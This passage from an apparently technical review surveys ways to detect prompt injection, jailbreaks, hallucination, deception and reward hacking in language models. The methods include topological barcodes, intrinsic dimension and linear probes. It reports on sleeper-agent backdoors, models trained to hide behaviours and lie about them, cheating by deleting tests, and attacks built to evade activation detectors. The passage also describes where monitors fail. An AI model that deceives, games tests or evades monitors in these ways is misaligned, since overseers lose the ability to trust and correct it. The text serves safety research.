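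Fay and colleagues also tested a set of attacks that included some designed to evade an activation-based detector. At layer 16 of Mistral, the number of loops fell from 12 in the clean barcode to 4 in the attack barcode, and the median death of 0-bars rose from 56.1 to 58.9. But the mean death fell from 55.4 to 51.7, which they attribute to a few attack activations lying very close together. Sample size also complicates the comparison. The clean barcode has 64 0-bars and the attack barcode has 50. Each point starts one 0-bar, so the attack cloud apparently had fewer points, and a smaller sample usually has wider gaps and fewer loops.

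Dividing all distances by their average would remove the effect of overall spread. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Coherent Representations* before comparing the shapes of two clouds, and they warn that ordinary Euclidean distance may work poorly in high dimensions. Rescaling would also make layers easier to compare. In Mistral, the mean birth of loops differed between clean and poisoned subsamples by 0.24 at layer 16 and by 14.7 at layer 32, but these differences are hard to compare if the whole cloud is larger at layer 32.

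### Following loops from layer to layer

Another option is to ignore distances and use only which points are each point's nearest neighbours. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) did this with zigzag persistence, which tracks a shape that can both gain and lose parts. At every layer, they linked each prompt's activation to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles. Between consecutive layers, they inserted the structure common to both to tell whether a loop in one layer continued into the next. The bars in this barcode measure how many layers a loop lasts, not how large it is.

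They applied the method to four models with 32 layers each, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 16 sets of 500 prompts. They describe four phases:

- In the early layers, many loops form and quickly vanish, as the prompts change neighbours.
- In the middle layers, long-lived loops form, so the prompts keep more of their relative positions.
- In the later layers, there are only small adjustments.
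- In the last two or three layers, the prompts change neighbours rapidly again, probably as the model prepares its output.

To check these phases, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed blocks of five adjacent layers and tested the models on Winogrande, a set of common-sense questions. Removing early layers lowered accuracy almost to the level of guessing, while removing layers after the middle phase had little effect, except near the end of the model.

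They then used the barcodes to choose which layers to remove permanently. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the full Mistral model scored 62.4%. It scored 53.2% after this pruning, compared with 38.2% when they used two existing similarity measures to choose the same number of layers. But the similarity measures worked better on Llama 2, with 44.0% against 37.4%, and equally well on Llama 3.

These experiments used ordinary text, mathematics and code, not attacks. Their method would be a good check on the prompt injection results, because spreading a cloud of points out uniformly doesn't change which points are nearest neighbours. However, the method still requires choosing how many neighbours to use. Gardinazzi and colleagues used four because this gave the most loops, and they acknowledge that deciding how to connect the points is a delicate step.

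### Getting a cloud from one prompt

In a separate analysis, Fay and colleagues built a two-dimensional cloud of thousands of points from each prompt. Each point represents one coordinate of the activation, with its value in one layer on the horizontal axis and its value in the next layer on the vertical axis.

The study compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts. In Mistral, the total length of 1-bars was greater for clean prompts in the early layers and for poisoned prompts in later ones. Llama 3 8B also showed a reversal, but Phi-3-mini did not. These are differences between averages, so they don't show how often the method would classify a single prompt correctly. The barcodes are also no longer coordinate-free, because rotating the residual stream would change the coordinate values and move the points.

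*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) uses a stored set of harmless prompts instead. It finds the harmless prompts closest to a new one and tracks how their ranking by distance changes from the first layer to the last. It uses all layers because a jailbreak can look malicious in some and harmless in others. When attackers adapt to a detector, the activations of jailbreaks and harmless prompts can become inseparable within any one layer. The method shows how a distance-based tool can assess a single prompt, although it doesn't compute a barcode.

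### Hallucinations in the attention graph

A model's attention gives another cloud for a single input, with one point per token. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) use this cloud to find hallucinations, here meaning statements that a supplied source text doesn't support. Their method, TOHA, sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention weight between them. It treats all prompt tokens as already joined, then adds up the lengths of the 0-bars. They prove that this sum equals the total length of the shortest set of links that attaches every response token to the prompt, directly or through other response tokens.

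Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives a prompt token an attention weight of 0.7, so its distance from the prompt is 0.3. The second gives the first a weight of 0.6, and its largest weight on any prompt token is 0.2, so its shortest link has length 0.4. The two lengths add up to 0.7, or 0.35 per token. If the first token had given at most 0.1 to any prompt token, the shortest links would be 0.4 between the two response tokens and 0.8 from the second token to the prompt, or 0.6 per token. A higher score means that the response is less strongly connected to the prompt.

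TOHA averages this score over at most ten attention heads, which it selects using labelled examples. Fifty examples were enough for stable results. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for Mistral-7B. AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | TOHA | Best of eight other methods |
|---|---|---|
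| MS MARCO (long answers) | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| CNN/DM and recent news (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CoQA (conversations) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| XSum (very short summaries) | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Some of the other methods compare several answers to the same question, and Bazarova and colleagues limited the number of extra answers to keep the amount of computation similar across methods. When they did not join the prompt tokens in advance, AUC on MS MARCO fell below 0.4 for both models they tested.

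Attention weights also don't depend on the coordinates chosen for queries and keys. But TOHA would probably miss prompt injection. The injected instruction is part of the prompt, so a response that follows it could be strongly connected to the prompt and get a low score.

In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) apply zigzag persistence to a single answer. They average the attention weights over all heads in a layer, keep only the strongest links, and track loops from layer to layer. A classifier trained on labelled answers then takes the barcode as input. They expected true statements to have loops that last through many layers and hallucinations to have many short-lived ones. The table compares their best version with LLM-Check, an earlier method that also uses attention, on Wikipedia-style passages that people had labelled.

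| Model | HalluZig AUC | LLM-Check AUC | Hallucinations HalluZig caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 46% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 36% |

Using only the first 70% of layers gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them. But HalluZig missed more than half of the hallucinations, even at a false alarm rate that is high for a busy system.

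Topology also may not be the best way to read an attention graph. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network on graphs that include both attention weights and activations. They proved that the network can reproduce several earlier attention-based scores, and it consistently outperformed other leading methods in their experiments. A learned graph model is therefore worth trying before a hand-designed barcode if a team has enough labelled answers.

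### Computing cost

Computing loops takes much more time and memory than computing clusters. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs but 11.4 billion possible triangles, and doubling the number of points multiplies the possible triangles by eight. Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory per barcode on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. On four A100s, the 128 barcodes for one layer took about 10 minutes, and five layers of one model took about 50 minutes.

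That is practical for an occasional audit but far too slow for checking each prompt before a model answers. Methods that use only 0-bars don't need triangles. TOHA was about seven times faster than SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's answer with other answers to the same question, even when SelfCheckGPT generated just one extra answer.

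## What does the number of dimensions in use reveal?

Estimating intrinsic dimension takes less computation than computing a barcode of loops, because it uses only the distances from each point to a few of its neighbours. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even when curled or crumpled. Similarly, an activation with 4,096 numbers might vary locally in only 20 independent ways.

Principal component analysis gives a different count from intrinsic dimension because it uses only straight directions. A crumpled sheet has intrinsic dimension 2, but it extends in all three directions of the room, so its linear count is 3. The gap can be much larger, since a curve has intrinsic dimension 1 but can wind through hundreds of dimensions.

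### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest one. This ratio, μ, is usually close to 1 in high dimensions.

To see why, draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. A ball with half the radius has a quarter of the area on a sheet of paper, but only about a millionth of the volume in 20 dimensions. The nearest neighbour is therefore almost never less than half as far away as the second one. For a cloud of dimension d,

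P(ratio is larger than μ) = μ^(−d)

The average of ln μ is then 1/d, so the estimate for N points is

d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose the logarithms of the ratio between second- and first-neighbour distances add up to 50 for 1,000 activations. Their mean is 0.05, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20, and a typical second neighbour is about 5% farther away than the first. For points spread over a two-dimensional sheet, the mean would be 0.5, and a typical second neighbour would be about 65% farther away.

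Facco and colleagues estimate d by fitting a line to the sorted ratios, leaving out the largest 10% because a few extreme ratios can distort the fit. With 2,500 points, they estimated 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, they estimated 22.16 without the largest 10% of ratios and 6.05 when they kept them all.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) extended the method to more distant neighbours in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. Their estimator, Gride, can compare the distances to a point's 64th and 128th neighbours, for example. Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, and varying which neighbours are used shows how the estimate changes with the size of the neighbourhood.

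### The peak in the middle layers

In 2019, Ansuini and others found that the estimated dimension in image networks rises over the early layers and falls towards the output. Researchers soon looked for the same rise and fall in language models. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the dimension in five models with about 7 billion parameters. They used sets of 10,000 passages, each 20 tokens long, and took the activation at the last token of each passage. The estimates were in the tens, although each activation had 4,096 numbers. In most models the dimension peaked between layers 6 and 20, and a smaller peak followed near the end.

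The main peak was much lower for text with shuffled words, and untrained models did not have one. Around the peak, probes for grammar and meaning began to work well, and activations from different models predicted each other. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks the stage where a model first forms an abstract representation of its input.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of six smaller models, found similar profiles. TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19 to 22 dimensions in every model, although the activations had between 768 and 2,048 numbers. The models may have something in common in how they represent language, but TwoNN could also give similar values for all of them if its estimates level off at high dimensions.

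*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence that the peak concerns language. It compares sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which nests one clause inside the other. In six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, representations of the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension, usually from around the peak onwards. The words were otherwise the same, so vocabulary can't explain the difference.

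Schulte and Rügamer (2026) object in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Their proof relies on the fact that a layer can stretch the distance between two activations by at most a fixed factor. Such a layer can fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn it into a solid block. In language models, the true dimension is zero in every layer because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of prompts.

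They traced the rising estimates to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.2, adding 1 to both reduces the ratio from 1.2 to 1.1. If every point had these ratios, the estimated dimension would rise from about 5.5 to 10.5. Schulte and Rügamer also found that the estimates rise and fall with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. The peak may therefore reflect the linear count more than the dimension of a curved surface.

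However, Facco and colleagues were looking for the number of "soft" directions, in which the data vary noticeably, rather than the true dimension. A layer can increase this number by amplifying variation that was too small to matter. On this reading, the peak could still mark a real change in processing, but calling its height the dimension of a manifold would be misleading.

### Untruthful answers

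Local intrinsic dimension is defined for a single activation rather than a whole cloud of activations, so a monitor could compute it for a single answer. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) proposed that untruthful answers have a higher local intrinsic dimension than truthful ones. They reasoned that a false answer mixes the patterns of human text in the prompt with the model's own patterns, which makes the activations more complex.

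They collected 2,000 answers from Llama 2 for each of four sets of questions and took the activation at the last token of each answer. With r_j for the distance to the jth neighbour, the local dimension is

d = 1 / average of ln(r₅₀₀ / r_j), for j from 1 to 499

They then corrected for curvature and uneven density. The average AUC was 0.75 for the 7B model and 0.76 for the 13B model, compared with 0.61 and 0.62 for a classifier trained on activations from 3,000 labelled examples. Two later studies found the opposite ranking. The table compares results from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) with those of Yin and colleagues on the three question sets both used.

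| Question set | Llama-2-7B (Yin): local dimension | Llama-2-7B (Yin): trained classifier | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Wang): local dimension | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Wang): trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

The studies used different models and different rules for marking answers as correct. Wang and colleagues also noticed that their Llama model often kept writing after answering, which makes the last token less informative. But Mistral usually stopped promptly, and local dimension still averaged only 0.56 with that model, compared with 0.85 for the trained classifier.

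The classifiers in the table are small neural networks, but a linear probe does well too. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Local dimension reached an AUC of 0.51 to 0.58, while linear probes reached 0.80 to 0.97. The results suggest that this gap arises because correct and incorrect answers form two clouds that differ mainly in their centres. Moving a cloud doesn't change the distances inside it, so two clouds of the same shape have the same dimension wherever they are.

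The original study also used large neighbourhoods of 500 answers, a quarter of the 2,000 in total. An unusual answer is about equally far from all the others, which brings its distance ratios close to 1 and raises its estimated dimension. The score may therefore have picked out unusual answers, which were more often false in some datasets than in others. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that geometric scores can vary more between subject areas than between true and false answers, so a threshold chosen for one area may fail in another.

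Dimension was more useful for choosing which layer to probe. Wang and colleagues trained their probe at the first substantial peak in dimension, which they think reflects meaning, and avoided the later peak, which they attribute to surface details of the next word. Averaged over five question sets, this gave an AUC of 0.73 for Llama and 0.85 for Mistral, compared with 0.68 and 0.81 for the layer with the highest dimension. Training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss did about as well as using the first peak, but took about 30 seconds instead of 10.

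### Malicious prompts

In 2018, Ma and others reported that adversarial images differ from ordinary ones in local dimension. Attackers have since defeated detectors that rely on this difference with adaptive attacks, which optimise an input to fool both the detector and the model.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated each prompt's token activations as a point cloud and estimated its dimension at every layer of Llama 3 8B. They then trained a logistic regression on these estimates to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. Each of the three datasets had 3,000 prompts of each kind, and each prompt was 500 to 1,000 tokens long.

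They compared this with two language models trained to flag unsafe text, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and with a classifier that used the model's uncertainty at each layer. To measure uncertainty, they used a learned linear map to predict the next token from each layer's activations. The study doesn't include a linear probe trained directly on the activations, so this classifier is its closest comparison to a direction-based method.

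| Dataset | Dimension at each layer | Uncertainty at each layer | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% | 58% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% | 52% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% | 67% |

The comparison with the guard models is uneven because those models applied their own general safety rules, while the other two classifiers were trained on examples from the same dataset. All the harmless texts in the "Attack" dataset came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers and code, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing ordinary documents from prompts, without recognising an attack.

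The method also needs long prompts. With prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, its accuracy fell to 79%, 60% and 89% on the three datasets, while the uncertainty classifier stayed at 94% or above.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that a prompt's dimension rises with its surprisal, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Shuffling the words raises both. The detector may therefore respond to strange wording, in which case it could flag harmless gibberish and miss a fluent malicious request. A fair test would compare harmless and malicious prompts with similar surprisal.

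### Changes during fine-tuning

*Less is More* (2025) used local dimension to study what fine-tuning changes. The researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels. They then took 60,000 token activations from the last layer and applied TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbours of each.

The average dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations on new MultiWOZ conversations, but changed by only about 0.1 on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. An auditor could perhaps use this difference to test whether a developer had trained a model on a particular kind of text. The result wouldn't show what the model had learned from it, and the auditor would have to suspect the right kind of text first.

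Local dimension can also reveal changes in how a model learns. In one experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers modulo 197. All of them soon got the training examples right, but only those trained on enough examples later learned to solve new problems. In these models, the dimension on the training data dropped as accuracy on new problems began to rise. In the models that never generalised, the dimension rose and then stayed mostly flat. In another experiment, an emotion classifier's dimension fell from 9.9 to 7.3 after one pass through the training data, then rose to about 8 as the classifier began to overfit.

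However, a fall in dimension is not always a good sign. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions on 756 varied tasks, the dimension of its representations tended to rise with its accuracy, and the two often dipped together. Training on many tasks may add variation that training on a single task removes. *Less is More* compares dimension with loss and accuracy but not with probes, so it is unclear whether a probe would detect the same changes sooner.

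### Many causes, one number

The estimated dimension can change with the inputs even when the model stays the same. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared 10,000 passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a much higher dimension. But when the researchers used 25 different words from each class, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

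This happens because activations for the same word tend to cluster together. The first comparison had more than 2,600 different nouns, with about four passages each, so most of the 128 neighbours used in the estimate ended in different nouns. It had only about 43 prepositions, with some 230 passages each, so all the neighbours of a typical passage could end in the same preposition. The noun estimate therefore measured differences between words, while the preposition estimate measured differences between contexts of the same word. With N passages and k neighbours, the estimate starts to measure differences between words at N/k different words, which is about 78 here. Baroni and colleagues found that longer inputs also tend to have a higher dimension.

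Sample size causes a separate bias. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes four times as many points on a sheet but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. Neighbours in high dimensions are therefore rarely close enough for the assumption of even spread to hold. When Yin and colleagues tested TwoNN on 1,000 artificial points with a true dimension of 20, it estimated 17.5. Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimate grows steeply as the true dimension increases.

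More data can make noise a bigger problem. Facco and colleagues spread points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points the estimated dimension was 2, but it rose as they added points, because neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. They suggest repeating the estimate at several sample sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant. Cheng and colleagues did the same with a range of neighbourhood sizes.

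*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) proposes a correction for the sample-size bias. The method generates as many normally distributed points as there are in the real data, with a known dimension, and uses them to calibrate the conversion from distance ratios to dimension. This should help most when the activations are spread roughly like the generated points, but it can't correct for differences in vocabulary or length.

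*Less is More* also replies that only changes in dimension matter, not the absolute values. Schulte and Rügamer's proof weakens this defence for comparisons between layers, but it doesn't rule out comparing the same layer before and after fine-tuning on identical texts. To compare attacks with ordinary prompts, a safety team would need to match the two sets for length, number of examples and final tokens.

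## Can a linear probe show that a model is deceiving or cheating?

Unlike a similarity score, a barcode or an estimated dimension, a linear probe classifies a single input by a specific property, such as whether an answer is a lie. Someone must first choose that property and label examples of it. For deception, getting the right labels has been harder than training an accurate classifier.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

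To build a deception probe, a researcher collects answers labelled honest or deceptive, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes two simple ways to get a direction from them. Logistic regression takes the dot product w · h of a direction w and the activation h, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid to get the probability of deception. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference of means needs no training:

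w = average deceptive activation − average honest activation

In both cases, the probe flags an answer when w · h exceeds a threshold.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose two honest answers have activations (0, 0) and (4, 4), and two deceptive ones have (1, 0) and (5, 4). The difference of means is (1, 0). Along this direction, the honest answers score 0 and 4 and the deceptive ones score 1 and 5, so no threshold separates the groups. Logistic regression finds a direction close to (1, −1), along which both honest answers score 0 and both deceptive ones score 1. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, but subtracting it from the first cancels the variation they share.

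Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates the labelled groups, while the difference of means is the average displacement from one group to the other. Because the difference of means transforms like a steering vector, stretching the representation space unevenly can change which answers it flags.

An answer has many tokens, and the researcher has to combine their scores. Averaging works for short texts, but if 10 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005. Kramár, Engels and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their best hand-designed probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, while an older design missed 88%, according to *AI safety at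 the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. These probes contain a small neural network, so they are not strictly linear.

The last step is to choose a threshold. Researchers often pick a false alarm rate, such as 1%, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

### What does a working probe prove?

A probe may work on new examples because it learned the task itself, rather than because the network represents the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's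 selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on real tags are almost identical, but the large neural network could learn nearly any labelling, so its success is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. Selectivity is still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

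*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) extends the worry from the probe to the network. A weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, so a linear probe on a wide network might read a property that the network never learned in training.

They tested this in a simulation where every input depended on two hidden numbers. Fixed random waves turned these into 256 values, which a small neural network processed. They scored a linear probe by R², the share of the hidden numbers' variance that it predicts. With random, untrained weights, R² was already close to 1 when the network was about 100 units wide. Probe accuracy therefore couldn't distinguish a wide trained network from a wide random one, but three other tests often could.

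Reverse prediction runs the probe backwards and predicts the activations from the property:

reverse R² = 1 − (unpredicted variance of the activations / their total variance)

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. One equals the property and has variance 1, and the other is unrelated to it and has variance 9. A linear probe can predict the property perfectly from the activation, so the forward R² is 1. But the property accounts for only a tenth of the activation's total variance, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

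In simulated networks 1,024 units wide, the forward R² was 1.00 for two networks trained to report the hidden numbers. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for a random network. The penalty probably matters because reading a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalizing large weights favors putting the numbers along directions with a lot of variance.

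Spectral concentration measures to what extent the leading principal components are linear functions of the property. In the network trained with the penalty, the two leading components explained 99.6% of the variance and matched the two hidden numbers. In the random network, its two leading components explained about 25%.

The transfer test trains a probe in one setting and applies it in another. Kutluozen and colleagues ran this test on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, using scenes they drew in two visual styles with the same arrangement of people and animals. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For an untrained copy of the model, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

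DINOv3 fell between the two extremes. In one version of its activations, probes recovered the positions with an R² of 0.88, but predicting the activations from the positions gave an R² of only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. Training had increased the share of the activations that the positions explained, but that share was still small.

The paper applies its tests only to simulations and image models, so they have not yet been used to check deception probes. Low scores on reverse prediction would not be surprising for these probes, because a language model's activations represent many things besides honesty. Transfer is the most useful test for safety, because a monitor will be used in situations that its training examples did not cover.

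### Where do labels for deception come from?

Researchers can't look up whether a model meant to deceive, so they have to create honest and deceptive examples themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an influential way to do this in 2025, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Apollo inserted simple statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's answers. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. Apollo discarded the last five tokens so that the activations came from before it was clear whether the statement was true or false.

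The label records only which instruction the model received. The text is the same in both cases, so logistic regression has to use the instruction's effect on the activations. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that the probe was then tried on scenarios in which a model deceived without being told to. The probe achieved an AUC above 0.96 on tests such as concealing insider trading.

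Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) used even less information. Anthropic had trained models to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt set off harmful behaviour. The researchers built each probe by contrasting the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Such probes predicted with an AUC above 0.99 when the models would misbehave, although the researchers used neither the trigger nor examples of the harmful behaviour to build them.

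Apollo's design worked much better on some kinds of deception than on others when Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The earlier results had suggested that one general direction might be enough to catch many kinds of deception. In the new test, the AUC ranged from 0.984, where the prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374, where a role pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

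They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer and the statements each accounted for less than 3%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC on the hardest dataset from 0.374 to 0.697. Across all ten datasets, the standard instructions averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this requires knowing the results in advance.

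Probes trained on labelled examples from each dataset did much better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe could therefore distinguish deceptive from honest examples in almost every dataset, but training on one kind of deception often produced the wrong direction for another.

### What happens with new kinds of lies?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, begins by repeating Apollo's work. Apollo had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by its average token score. When they set the threshold from those averages, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

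They next tested the method on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They gave the models varied instructions to lie or be honest about trivia, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5. The method tended to work better on more capable models.

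Lies that came from training were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. For example, one version assumed that the user was female and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept examples in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it was denying.

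Apollo's probe fell from a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these trained ones. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still contained some information about which answers were lies, but the threshold no longer separated them from honest answers. The probe also failed when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide what it assumed about the user's gender, so at least for that lie, the failure was due to the kind of lie and not just the fine-tuning.

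Their own probe did better. After the model answers, the researchers ask it "Did you lie?" and the probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no". The probe scored 0.85 on the prompted gender secret, but only 0.65 across all the trained lies. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can contribute to an audit but can't support a high-confidence claim that a model lacks some hidden goal.

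von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for what such probes respond to instead of lies. They had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. The false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones an ordinary prompt, so a probe could do well just by recognising the prompt. To rule this out, they also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

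Another test separated truth from obedience to instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives the AUC of selected probes for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Source of the probe's labels | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
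| Instruction to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

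The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included questions where the instruction demanded the wrong answer, so the probe could not learn to detect obedience instead of truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. Its high scores on the characters are better evidence because the training data contained no such characters.

Obedience may also explain an error that Natarajan and colleagues found. They told a model to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, then asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, as a probe that responds to disobedience would. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

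Removing known confusions may leave others. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for confusions, yet had an AUC of 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The labels are also open to dispute, because a model that plays a flat-earther on request is not deceiving anyone in the usual sense. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts the answer the model gives as an ordinary assistant and could still mislead a user.

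### Catching a model that cheats

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by deleting a test that a program fails. It is easier to label than deception because it often leaves traces in files.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, cheated in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Cheating here includes copying remembered solutions when the instructions were to solve the problem independently.

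Goodfire made its probe by taking a difference of means over simple, artificial code examples. It reports that its probes worked well beyond their training data and caught cheating that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. To interpret the direction, Goodfire looked for internet passages that scored highly on it. One described computer makers who design for a speed test rather than for actual speed, and another described an image system that hid information it would need later. These passages are good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure. But they are texts about cheating, so a monitor would also need to distinguish a model that cheats from one that discusses cheating.

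Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. For 136,900 of these, GPT-5.4 compared the original and final tests, the code and the results, and judged whether Qwen3-8B had tried a shortcut. A simple rule labelled the rest. Human reviewers, with help from a language model, audited 305 cases and agreed with 97% of the labels.

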